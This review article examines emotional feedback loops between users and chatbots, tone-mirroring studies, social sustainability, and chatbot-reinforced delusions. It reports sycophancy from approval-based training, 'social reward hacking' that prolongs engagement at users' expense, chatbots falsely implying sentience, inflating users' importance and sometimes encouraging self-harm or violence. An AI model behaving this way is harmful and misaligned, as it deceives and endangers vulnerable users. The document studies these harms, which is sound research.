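# Emotional feedback loops between users and conversational AI, and their effects on social sustainability

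## What is an emotional feedback loop with a chatbot, and what is social sustainability?

An emotional feedback loop with a chatbot is a cycle in which a user's feelings shape the chatbot's replies, and the replies shape the user's later feelings or use of the program. For example, a man who has just moved to a new city writes to a chatbot late on a Monday that he has spoken to nobody all weekend and that his old friends have probably forgotten him. The chatbot replies warmly, tells him his hurt is natural and then asks about the friend he misses most. He writes for another half an hour, feels better and goes to bed, and on Tuesday he opens the program two hours earlier than he had on Monday.

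His loneliness led him to message the chatbot, his message shaped the reply, and the relief he felt made him more likely to return. The effect over the following weeks depends on whether the feedback is amplifying, which enlarges a change with each round, or damping, which shrinks it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man's loneliness is 10 points above its usual level. If 80% of that excess remains after each evening's conversation, it falls to 8 points, then to 6.4, and is almost gone within two weeks. If each evening instead leaves the excess at 120% of what it was, perhaps because he now stays in to chat, it rises to 12 points, then to 14.4.

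A loop can damp one quantity while amplifying another. The man's sadness may fall every night while his hours with the chatbot rise every week. Amplification is not bad in itself. A little confidence might lead him to ring his friend, and a good call would make him more confident. *Decoding dynamic emotional valence in GenAI interactions* summarises research by Glickman and Sharot, who found that feedback between people and AI affects perception, emotion and social judgement, and may bias it. To interpret a finding about a loop, readers therefore need to know which quantity the researchers followed and for how long.

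People formed this kind of attachment to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist with simple preprogrammed rules. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel et al., 2025) recounts a recollection by its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, whose secretary had watched him work on the program for months but still asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Users today likewise report feeling connected to chatbots that they know cannot care for them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review from the science of relationships, calls this "dual consciousness".

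### Four loops

Emotional feedback loops with a chatbot run on four timescales: the turns of a conversation, weeks of use, the chatbot's training on people's reactions, and changes in the user's social surroundings.

Within a conversation, the loop takes only seconds to complete, and the conversation history carries feelings forward. A language model, the program that writes a chatbot's replies, does not retain earlier messages, so the surrounding software sends it the conversation so far each time, up to a maximum length. A despairing sentence from twenty minutes earlier can therefore still affect the tone of a reply. One common result is mirroring, a chatbot's tendency to match the emotional tone of the user's message. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a qualitative study of Reddit discussions, found that users and chatbots produce support jointly, through validation, prompts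 to reflect and company.

This loop may be tighter than the one between a person and a social media feed. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, whereas a chatbot writes its answer in response to the objection or fear the user has just expressed. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, call this "feedback-loop tightening". They offer it as a hypothesis about design, since nobody has yet compared the size of the two effects.

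Over weeks of use, the user's habits and expectations change. In addition to the conversation history, some products have a stored memory, which saves details from earlier sessions and inserts them into later ones, so a friend the man mentioned on Monday can appear in a reply on Thursday. Mistaken details can persist along with useful ones. Kirk and colleagues expect memory and personalisation to make an exchange feel more like a relationship, because each side's behaviour comes to affect the other, past exchanges shape present ones, and a replacement would no longer be good enough. A chatbot's manner also matters. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a three-week experiment that varied how much a chatbot disclosed about "itself". When it disclosed more, participants also disclosed more and felt closer to it.

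The position paper by Li and colleagues gives a hypothetical example of how this could go wrong without any single bad reply. A user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every answer acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Across sessions, though, the assistant keeps validating the same account in terms the user has already accepted, and other explanations become harder to consider. Li and colleagues draw on media research on "reinforcing spirals", in which what people choose to see changes them and so changes what they choose next. They stress that such spirals do not always escalate; other people and events can weaken them.

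The training loop takes months and involves many people. Developers first train a language model on very large amounts of writing, which teaches it to continue a text plausibly. They then show people several answers to the same message and record which one each person prefers. They usually use those choices to build a second program, a reward model, which scores new answers by how much people would probably like them. Finally, they adjust the language model over many rounds so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Companies can also train on ordinary users' reactions, such as ratings of replies.

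Feelings enter this process because people may prefer a comforting answer regardless of how it affects them later. The best-known side effect is sycophancy, which means affirming a user's views or actions whether or not the affirmation is warranted. Kirk and colleagues describe it as a by-product of training systems to maximise approval. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources by Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), adds that such training can amplify supportive and deferential language, which makes a chatbot more pleasant to use but also more likely to agree when the situation is ambiguous. One group's preference for reassurance can shape the answers a stranger reads months later, which is why researchers study training on user feedback as a possible cause of harm. *Tool or Companion?* lists retraining, simulated empathy and excessive validation as ways chatbots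 may gradually change how users see themselves and others, and it separates the mechanisms that have direct evidence from those that remain conjecture.

The slowest loop involves the people around the user. People learn how to get on with others mostly from others' reactions, such as a friend going quiet after a harsh remark. *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (2026) argues that a chatbot which validates users regardless of what they say, or how they say it, does not give them this feedback. A person who handles friends less well might then receive less from them, and bring more loneliness back to the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues sketch a similar cycle, in which loneliness precedes strong attachment to AI and the attachment then grows at the expense of human bonds. Other people can also endorse the cycle or break it, and in the Reddit discussions community members sometimes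 legitimised support from an AI and sometimes challenged it. Of the four loops, this one matters most to a society and is the hardest to observe, because a person who grows lonelier while using a chatbot may be harmed by it, turning to it for relief, or both.

### Emotional dependence and socioaffective alignment

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot to manage feelings, with distress when it is unavailable or difficulty limiting its use. Heavy use alone does not meet this definition, since a person may chat every day and stop without trouble. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, measured dependence on its own scale, separately from loneliness, contact with other people and problematic use. Psychologists similarly distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it.

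The four loops also complicate the usual account of AI alignment, the effort to make systems pursue the goals that people actually have. Kirk and colleagues divide the usual procedure into a reward function, which is a statement of the goals, and a reward signal, which is a judgement of whether the system has met them. Researchers have often assumed for convenience that the goals are fixed and independent of the system. A chatbot that someone talks to every night can disturb both parts by changing what the person wants and how favourably they rate what they get.

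Kirk and colleagues propose socioaffective alignment, the aim that an AI system should serve users well within the social and psychological relationship it helps to create. They call the failure of this aim "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers did not want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more to clean up. In the social version, a system uses friendly or intimate cues to gain a short-term reward, such as a longer conversation or a better rating, in a way that harms the user's well-being over time. This can happen without the company or the user intending it.

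Three dilemmas follow, and none has a technical solution. The first is how far a chatbot should satisfy a user's present wish when challenging it would serve the user better in a year. The second concerns autonomy, because it is difficult to say which preferences are a person's own once conversations with a chatbot have changed them. The third is how to weigh good company from a machine against the need for other people. Kirk and colleagues argue from psychological theory and scattered cases, and they acknowledge that changes in users' preferences have received surprisingly little empirical study. They identify what could go wrong but don't estimate how often it does.

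### How common emotional use is

Any figure depends on which product it covers. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are mainly tools, though some people also confide in them. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer characters for friendship, romance or role-play. In the broad sense, an AI companion is any chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, so a general assistant can become one if someone uses it that way.

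Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and asked about companion apps separately. Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% turned to them for personal or emotional support at least occasionally, for example to talk through a relationship problem, while 64% used them very often for practical tasks. About 20% of the whole sample had ever tried a companion app, and nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice. Of those who had tried one, 7.6% used it daily, or about 1.5% of all respondents. Younger adults were more likely to seek emotional support from a chatbot, and men were less likely to.

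The respondents came from an online panel, and 93% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, so percentages of chatbot users are safer to generalise than percentages of the whole sample. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, describes a second British survey, with a sample of 2,028 people matched to the census. In the past year, 33% of them had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Four per cent of British adults is roughly two million people.

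People in distress appear more likely than other users to seek mental health help from generative AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help from it. Among users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

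Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that English-language companion apps have more than 16 million daily and 68 million monthly users worldwide. The think tank also found that four in five Britons aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, four times Enock and Margetts's figure for adults of all ages. Youth explains part of the gap, but respondents in the two surveys may also have had different products in mind.

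Analyzing conversations gives a different picture from surveying people. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations to find signs such as expressions of affection or requests for support. Most of the users they sampled wrote in a neutral or task-oriented way, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signs. Occasional emotional use is thus widespread, while intense use is concentrated in relatively few people. An average over all users could easily hide what happens to those few.

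### Social sustainability, and four tests for a chatbot

At this scale, chatbots may affect society as well as their users. Social sustainability, a term from the literature on development, is one way to frame that effect. *Social Sustainability* (McKenzie, 2004) traces the wider idea of sustainability to worries about environmental damage in the 1960s. In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development gave the definition that most later writers start from, that development should meet the needs of the present without leaving future generations unable to meet their own. Writers then divided sustainability into environmental, economic and social parts, and in the late 1990s John Elkington's "triple bottom line" brought all three into company reporting. The social part lagged behind, which McKenzie blames on the difficulty of quantifying it and the habit of treating society as a means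 to environmental or commercial ends.

McKenzie's working definition of social sustainability covers both "a life-enhancing condition within communities" and the process by which communities can reach it. Signs of that condition include fair access to services, fairness between generations, and a community's ability to meet its own needs. McKenzie also quotes a definition that the Western Australian Council of Social Services developed out of concern about housing for people on low incomes. Under that definition, social sustainability exists when institutions and relationships support the capacity of present and future generations to create healthy, liveable communities, and such communities are equitable, diverse, connected and democratic. Littig and Griessler's 2005 definition, reproduced in UNC Charlotte's *Defining social sustainability*, adds human dignity and the satisfaction of a broad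 set of human needs.

No definition has won general acceptance. In *Redefining 'sustainability'*, de Fine Licht and Folland (2025) object that McKenzie's wording leaves it unclear whether social sustainability is a condition or a process, restricts it to communities, and includes more values than anyone could measure. They propose instead that a thing is sustainable if and only if it contains a sufficient level of net value over time. "Net" means that harms count against benefits, and "sufficient" requires a threshold. The value must also be actual, so a poor city that could flourish but never does is not sustainable. By the same reasoning, support that an app could give but doesn't would not count toward its sustainability. The formula deliberately leaves open which values to count, so it cannot replace the older lists, but it does constrain how they are applied.

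Social sustainability has no agreed definition as applied to chatbots. A workable one, drawn from these sources, is a society's capacity to maintain its relationships, mutual support, well-being and fairness over time. Four tests for a chatbot follow from this definition.

The test of human ties comes from the emphasis on connected communities. A chatbot passes if its users keep or gain contact with other people and support from them. It fails if it causes displacement, meaning that chatbot use replaces time with other people or support from them. In the opening example, the result depends on whether the man rings his friend.

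The test of users' own capacities comes from the Australian council's emphasis on what people can do for themselves, and it matches Kirk and colleagues' concern with competence and autonomy. It covers the ability to calm down without help, tolerate disagreement and make decisions. A chatbot could strengthen these abilities by helping a user rehearse a hard conversation, or weaken them by making the conversation seem unnecessary.

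The Australian council applied equity to all its other principles, with particular attention to the poorest and most vulnerable, and equity requires a fair distribution of benefit and harm. A small average benefit would not be enough if the harm fell mainly on the heavy users whom Phang and colleagues identified, or on people in severe distress. A chatbot might also do the most good for people who have nobody else to talk to, and a rule written for the average user could take it away from them.

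Durability of support matters because every definition of social sustainability includes a time dimension. De Fine Licht and Folland allow for temporary dips in value, provided that it soon recovers and nothing in place will end it permanently. Support from a chatbot can stop abruptly when a company changes or closes its product, and Kirk and colleagues cite reports of heartbreak and grief among users after such events. Support can last without permanent use, though. De Fine Licht and Folland observe that a short project can make a community more sustainable and then end. Similarly, a man who talks to a chatbot for two months, finds friends in his new city and deletes the app has received lasting support from it, even though his departure would lower a company's count of daily users.

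The tests can conflict, and none of the definitions specifies how much of one good should make up for a lack of another. McKenzie warned that all-purpose indicators tend to be too general to use, and that a list of indicators can describe a community in detail without showing what caused its condition. Metrics for chatbots, such as loneliness scores or records of contact with friends, have both problems.

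## How do feelings and replies shape each other within a conversation?

The loop within a conversation is the easiest of the four to measure, because researchers can score every message in order. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*. They had 334 American adults chat with an AI and 193 others write journal entries on the same topics, then asked both groups how happy they felt.

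The chats took place between December 2023 and January 2024 and ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The model's hidden instructions described an "empathic and therapeutic chatbot" that should treat users as if they were confiding in a trusted therapist. The numbers therefore come from one model under one set of instructions, and a current assistant or companion app could produce quite different ones.

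### Happiness after chatting and after journaling

The twelve shared topics ranged from gratitude and a perfect day to guilt, depression and hurt feelings. Journal writers spent about a minute on each topic, while chat participants discussed three randomly assigned topics for about five minutes each. After every entry or conversation, participants rated their current happiness from 0 (very unhappy) to 100 (very happy).

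Chat participants were happier than journal writers on nine of the twelve topics, and the gap widened as the topics became more painful. Heffner and colleagues ranked the topics by how happy journal writers felt after them, from gratitude at 1 to hurt feelings at 12. After adjustment for age, gender, education and depression, happiness fell by about 2.6 points with each step down the ranking among journal writers and by about 0.9 among chat participants. By these estimates, the groups barely differed on gratitude but differed by about 18 points on hurt feelings.

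The chatbot's replies are the most likely cause. Both groups began by answering the same prompt, and chat participants' first messages matched the journal entries in length and emotional tone. If the novelty of talking to an AI had changed how people approached the task, those first messages should have differed from the journal entries.

The comparison between chatting and journaling has weaknesses. Heffner and colleagues report randomly assigning topics, but not randomly assigning people to chat or journal, and the groups differed. Chat participants averaged 45 years old and 43% were women, while journal writers averaged 37 and 62% were women. The journal entries were also very short, at about 12 words excluding common words such as "the", so the journaling was a much smaller exercise than the repeated writing psychologists recommend. Because participants rated their happiness only after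 each conversation, the results don't show how much anyone's mood rose, only that people felt better after chatting than others did after journaling.

To explain the gap, Heffner and colleagues borrowed a finding from research on rewards, that momentary happiness depends on how events compare with expectations. A separate copy of GPT-4 scored the sentiment of each message, meaning the emotional tone of its words, from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). They then calculated a "sentiment prediction error", the difference between a message's score and the score they took the participant to expect. For the first message, the expected score was 5, the neutral midpoint. For each later message, it was the score of the participant's own first message. Their estimates give this formula:

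Happiness = baseline + 2.20 × first error + 0.55 × average middle error + 0.97 × last error

Suppose a woman writes four messages about a time when she felt very low, and they score 2, 3, 4 and 5. Her first error is −3, which lowers her predicted happiness by 6.6 points. Her later errors are +1, +2 and +3, which restore about 3.7 points. A journal writer who started the same way would have no later messages, so her predicted happiness would stay 6.6 points below the baseline.

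The formula was fitted only to chat participants, but it also worked fairly well for journal writers, with a correlation of 0.47 between its predictions and their average happiness. Its typical error for a single conversation was about 23 points on the 100-point scale, so it describes a tendency and cannot forecast how a given person will feel. Nobody asked participants what tone they expected, and the same results would fit a simpler interpretation, that people whose messages become more positive also report feeling better.

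### Mirroring with a positive bias

Heffner and colleagues found that the chatbot in this study partly mirrored its users' tone. Across conversations, the chatbot's average sentiment score (higher is more positive) was roughly 3.9 plus 0.59 times the user's. By that formula, a user who averaged 2 would receive replies averaging 5.1, and a user who averaged 8 would receive replies averaging 8.6. The chatbot's tone was more positive than the user's in 90% of cases, and the gap tended to be largest when the user's tone was most negative.

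On negative topics, users' tone also became more positive, by 0.94 points per exchange, while the chatbot's rose by 0.82. On positive topics, users' tone fell by 0.37 points per exchange and the chatbot's hardly changed. The user's tone and the chatbot's each independently predicted how happy the user felt at the end. Heffner and colleagues conclude that people discussing painful subjects gradually adopted the chatbot's positive tone.

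Part of the rise may come from how conversations usually progress. Someone who has just described the worst moment of their life can hardly become more negative, and will often go on to talk about how they coped. The journals can't be used to check this, because their writers wrote only once per topic.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined 131,484 conversations in which people sought advice, counselling or company from its chatbot. In conversations with at least six user messages, the company compared the user's first three messages with their last three. Users' language typically became slightly more positive, and Anthropic saw no clear negative spirals. However, Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that people may present a problem in their early messages and then discuss it in more neutral words. The analysis of tone also excluded role-play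 and measured only users' language, which may differ from what they felt.

### A worked model of the loop

Mirroring creates a loop only if influence also runs from the chatbot to the user. To estimate both directions, Heffner and colleagues used cross-lagged regression, a method that predicts each speaker's current score from both speakers' previous scores. The "cross" effects are those of one speaker on the other, and "lagged" means that the predictors come from an earlier point in time. The results fit into two equations:

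User's tone now = 0.21 × user's previous tone + 0.35 × chatbot's previous tone

Chatbot's tone now = 0.35 × user's previous tone + 0.18 × chatbot's previous tone

In these equations, "tone" means a departure from the usual course of such a conversation, so there are no constant terms. For both the user and the chatbot, the other's previous tone predicted the tone of their next message better than their own previous tone did. This effect was equally strong in both directions, so the user and the chatbot appeared to influence each other about equally.

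Suppose a user sends a message 2 points gloomier than usual while the chatbot's tone is normal. If nothing else disturbs the conversation, the equations give the following results.

| Exchanges later | User's departure | Chatbot's departure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.70 |
| 2 | −0.33 | −0.27 |
| 3 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 4 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The gloom spreads to the chatbot at first, and then both departures shrink by almost half with each exchange. Mathematicians summarise this behaviour with the system's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which its most persistent disturbance changes at each step. For these coefficients it is

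(0.21 + 0.18)/2 + √[((0.21 − 0.18)/2)² + 0.35 × 0.35] ≈ 0.55.

Because this value is below 1, the loop is a damping one.

In a simplified version of the model, both self-effects are 0.2 and both cross-effects are *k*. If the user and the chatbot are equally far below their usual tone, the next exchange multiplies the dip by 0.2 + *k*. When *k* is 0.35, the dip shrinks to 55% of its size with each exchange. When *k* is 0.8, the dip never fades, and at 0.9, a dip of 2 points becomes 2.2 and then 2.42. The cross-effects would therefore have to be more than twice as large as those in the study for a bad mood to grow by this route alone.

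These figures depend on how one reads the coefficients. Heffner and colleagues do not state whether they measured them in sentiment points or in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. As long as the spread of each speaker's scores stays steady, the choice of unit changes individual entries in the table but not the eigenvalue, because changing units multiplies one cross-effect and divides the other by the same amount. Timing matters more, because the regression predicts the chatbot's tone from the previous exchange, whereas a chatbot answers the message it has just received. If 0.35 describes that immediate response, the eigenvalue falls to about 0.42, although the threshold for growth remains about 0.8.

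Damping means that a conversation returns to its usual course, which depends on the topic and the chatbot's habitual tone and may not be cheerful. A chatbot with a bleak habitual tone could have the same coefficients and draw its users down. GPT-4's positive bias is therefore as important to the result as its mirroring.

One average also cannot describe every user. If the cross-effects are 0.28 in nine conversations out of ten and 0.98 in the tenth, the average is still 0.35. But with self-effects of 0.2, a disturbance in the tenth conversation grows by 18% at each exchange, so a 2-point dip exceeds 4.5 points after five exchanges. The conversations in the study averaged fewer than four exchanges, which leaves little time for such growth to show. A straight-line model would also miss any change in how the user responds after an hour or on a very bad night.

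The study found that the chatbot's previous tone accounted for 46% of the explained variation in the user's tone on positive topics and 69% on negative topics. People may be most responsive to a chatbot's tone when they talk about what hurts them. But since nobody varied that tone experimentally, some of the apparent influence could have another source. For instance, a grim topic may lower both speakers' scores throughout a conversation.

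In other settings, people have influenced the machine more than it has influenced them. *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen, 2025) analysed 3,230 contributions by museum visitors who took turns with a language model to write stories. The model's tone followed the visitors', but theirs did not reliably follow the model's. When two language models wrote the stories together, each model's tone followed the other's. If the chatbot had no effect on the user in the equations above, the eigenvalue would drop to 0.21, because no disturbance could travel all the way around the loop.

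Opinions show a similar imbalance. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied 266 people who considered controversial topics, some by reading fixed statements and others by talking with a chatbot. The participants' views barely changed, while the chatbots' stated positions changed more. Personal stories were the most likely part of a conversation to shift either side. That may help explain why people writing fiction in a museum kept their own tone while people describing hurt feelings did not.

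### Mirroring in companion apps

Conversations on companion apps can be longer and more intimate than those in a five-minute experiment. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied more than 30,000 conversations that people posted as screenshots on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, mainly in forums about Replika, Character.AI and similar products. One program extracted the text with about 90% accuracy, and another scored each turn from 0 to 1 for each of eight emotions, including joy, sadness and anger.

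The emotions expressed in the chatbots' replies resembled those in the users' messages. Chu and colleagues compared each user's turn with the reply by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two turns contain the same mix of emotions and 0 when they have none in common. The average was 0.46. They tested whether this figure differed from zero, which is a weak test because emotion scores cannot be negative and any overlap produces a positive number. A better test compared the emotional course of real conversations with that of users and chatbots paired at random. The real pairs were more similar, so the chatbots were doing more than repeating a stock emotional pattern.

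The strength of the mirroring depended on the emotion. For every 1-point rise in a user's joy, the reply's joy rose by 0.33, compared with 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger. If a user's anger rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the anger in the reply would rise by only about 0.07. The companions also expressed more joy and optimism than their users and less anger and disgust, much like GPT-4 in the experiment, although they expressed slightly more sadness.

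Chu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that chatbots "amplify" feelings. They looked at emotional spikes, defined as the first turn in which a user's score for an emotion passes 0.5. For all eight emotions, the chatbot's score after a spike rose above its own average for that emotion. But a reply can exceed the chatbot's average and still be much milder than the user's message. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot that usually scores 0.05 for anger might score 0.12 after a user's message scores 0.7. The test shows that chatbots express more of an emotion after users express it strongly. To show amplification, the researchers would need evidence that feelings grow from one exchange to the next.

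The response to abusive messages is more worrying. The chatbots played along with roughly 60 to 70% of users' sexual or violent spikes and refused or deflected fewer than 10%. These percentages are rough because the AI model that classified the replies agreed with human reviewers only 61% of the time.

Selection bias limits all of these results. People share conversations that are funny, shocking or touching, and more than a quarter of the posted ones contained extreme sexual, violent, harassing or self-harm content. Users also chose which moment to capture, and the median screenshot held five turns, with no record of how the user felt afterwards. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection over-represents extreme exchanges, so it can show what companion chatbots sometimes do but not how often. For seven of the eight emotions, the user's spike usually came before the chatbot's, which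 suggests that users lead the emotional shifts, at least in excerpts this short.

### Why mirroring comforts one user and deepens another's mood

A distressed message often contains a feeling and an interpretation of events. The man in the opening example feels lonely, and he also believes that his old friends have forgotten him. A sympathetic reply might acknowledge the feeling by saying that a weekend alone would hurt anyone. It might instead agree that his friends have let him down, which would give him a new reason to stay sad.

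*What Users Cannot See* (2026) builds this distinction into a scoring guide for emotional support. A reply earns marks for emotional validation when it shows that a person's reaction makes sense while staying neutral about the facts and who was right. The sentiment scores that Heffner and colleagues used cannot capture this distinction, because a warm sentence scores well whatever it endorses. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes how, when a person's interpretation is badly wrong, the exchange can strengthen a false belief on both sides.

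Acknowledgement alone may be enough for a person upset about a single event. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a research review, reports an experiment in which young adults vented to a chatbot or wrote in a journal. Venting to the chatbot reduced negative feelings more when people were moderately or highly agitated. The review adds that researchers do not yet know whether the relief comes from validation, coping advice or something else in the exchange.

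A responsive listener can make it easier for someone to keep returning to the same grievance. When friends go over a problem again and again, psychologists call it co-rumination, and it can bring the friends closer while leaving them more distressed. Louis Fréget, one of three researchers behind a large experiment on chatbots and loneliness, suggested to Fortune (2026) that conversations with AI may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody, though he had not measured this.

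Users want chatbots to respond differently to different moods. In *Social and Emotional Etiquette of Chatbots* (2020), a qualitative study that predates current chatbots, people wanted a chatbot to echo their happiness but to respond to their negative feelings with attention and practical support, not just reflect them. *Incongruent Positivity* (2025) compared human and AI replies to people seeking support on Reddit and warns that misplaced optimism can undermine help, particularly when the subject is grief or anxiety.

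Even with good human support, the emotional tone of a conversation does not always improve steadily. *Empath* (2026) traced emotions in conversations between grieving Black texters and volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American text-message service. Distress persisted even as the conversations moved gradually toward hope, and emotions changed in quite different ways from one texter to another. A chatbot tuned to raise sentiment as fast as possible could therefore score well and still leave a grieving person feeling unheard.

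Instead of mirroring a person's feelings, a chatbot can use reframing to help them see an event differently. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to either one session with a reframing chatbot or a survey alone. The chatbot had reduced distress a week later, and a smaller advantage seemed to remain after a month. The trial did not include a mirroring chatbot, so it cannot show that reframing works better than mirroring.

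Reframing doesn't help everyone either. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), negative emotion fell in 61% of participants after an AI offered new interpretations of their situation. Positive emotion rose in 32% and fell in 29%, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the average, which rose by just 0.05 on a five-point scale.

Expectations may account for some of these differences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text conversation. Participants knew whether their partner was a human or an AI, and both had the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic. Only the people who had chosen an AI rated its support above a human's. The same sympathetic reply may therefore comfort someone who wanted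 an AI but disappoint someone who had hoped for a person. Even welcome comfort may not grow with repeated conversations. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, people who chatted regularly with an AI were no better off than journal writers on most emotional measures, and their self-esteem fell.

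## When does a conversation make distress or delusion worse?

A sympathetic reply that endorses a user's interpretation of events may do little harm if the interpretation is roughly right, or if a friend soon corrects it. The risk grows when the interpretation is badly wrong and little in the user's life contradicts it. In the extreme case, the user develops a delusion, a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Delusions are one symptom of psychosis, which can also include hallucinations and disorganised thought.

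Journalists often call such cases "AI psychosis". *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses the term as a descriptive label rather than a diagnosis, and does not claim that chatbots cause psychosis.

### Mutual belief amplification

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains step by step how a user and a chatbot might strengthen a false belief together. Psychiatrists use "folie à deux" for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. Two of the researchers work in British mental health clinics and report seeing similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

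The process begins with the user's interpretation of an event. In one example, an employee tells a chatbot that the team went to lunch without them, asks whether they were deliberately excluded, and adds that they may be overthinking it. Because of confirmation bias, the tendency to give extra weight to information that fits an existing belief, the employee is likely to notice whatever in the reply supports their suspicion.

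The reply is often agreeable, partly because of how companies train chatbots. It might acknowledge that being left out hurts and add that such exclusion is rarely accidental. Chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, so the reply can sound like a second opinion from a well-informed outsider, even though it is based only on the employee's account. A chatbot can sway users who don't believe it is conscious. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of mind better than seeing it as conscious.

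The suspicion then stays in the conversation history. If the employee's next message drops the "maybe", the language model receives it along with its own earlier agreement, and will probably continue to assume that the exclusion is real. Stored memory can carry the same assumption into new conversations, and users can also do this by hand. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality. The user pasted the message into successive conversations, revising it along the way, and the chatbot eventually told the user that they had built a scaffold for consciousness.

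Meanwhile, other people become less likely to correct the belief. A colleague could explain that the lunch was a last-minute plan, but an employee who distrusts the team may not ask. Socially anxious people may also prefer a chatbot because it cannot reject them. They then have fewer chances to test a belief with other people and more time to discuss it with the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues call the result a "single-person echo chamber", in which users mistake amplified versions of their own interpretations for outside confirmation.

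Dohnány and colleagues expect people with mental illness to be at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence, and people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated. But the researchers describe much of their account as speculative and do not know how common the process is.

To test the idea, they simulated 300 conversations about the missed lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user and another played the chatbot. The simulated users had instructions to show different degrees of paranoia, and each chatbot had one of six manners, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each conversation ran for ten turns, and a third copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Paranoia in the chatbot's previous message predicted paranoia in the user's next one with a coefficient of 0.37, and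 the coefficient from user to chatbot was 0.45.

Paranoia therefore passed both ways between the simulated speakers. These coefficients alone do not show that the paranoia grew, because Heffner and colleagues found effects of similar size in a feedback loop that weakened over time.

The simulated users are a more serious limitation. A language model playing a paranoid employee produces the text the role calls for, whereas a real employee might be contradicted by colleagues or get bored and close the app. The same model also wrote and graded both sides of the conversation. Because the researchers told some chatbots to reinforce paranoia, the results cannot show how often an ordinary chatbot would do so. Dohnány and colleagues present the simulations as groundwork for controlled studies with people.

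### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues studied real conversations from 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some had answered a survey that the team ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and advertised online and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI. Several had already told their stories to journalists. The team excluded logs without evidence of delusion, so the study covers only cases in which problems had already developed.

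The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. The team listed 28 behaviours and had one of Google's Gemini models check every message for them. On a test sample of 560 messages, Gemini's labels matched the majority judgement of human raters 78% of the time.

Reflective summaries, which restate what the user has said to signal understanding, made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. Moore and colleagues count them as a sign of sycophancy, but therapists use the same technique, and an accurate summary of a bad day is harmless. Restating a delusion is riskier, because it puts the idea into the conversation history a second time, in the chatbot's words. The chatbots also often extended and praised the idea. They attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. One chatbot called a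 user's thoughts about stillness and machine sentience "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

Beliefs about the chatbot itself were also common. Chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romantic messages may have prolonged these conversations, or people may have sent them in conversations that would have been long anyway. One participant started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character.

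Some participants were in serious danger, and one died by suicide. Two researchers checked by hand the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. They responded worse to the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging it in only 16.7% of cases. Moore and colleagues give two figures, 17% and 33.3%, for how often the chatbots encouraged it.

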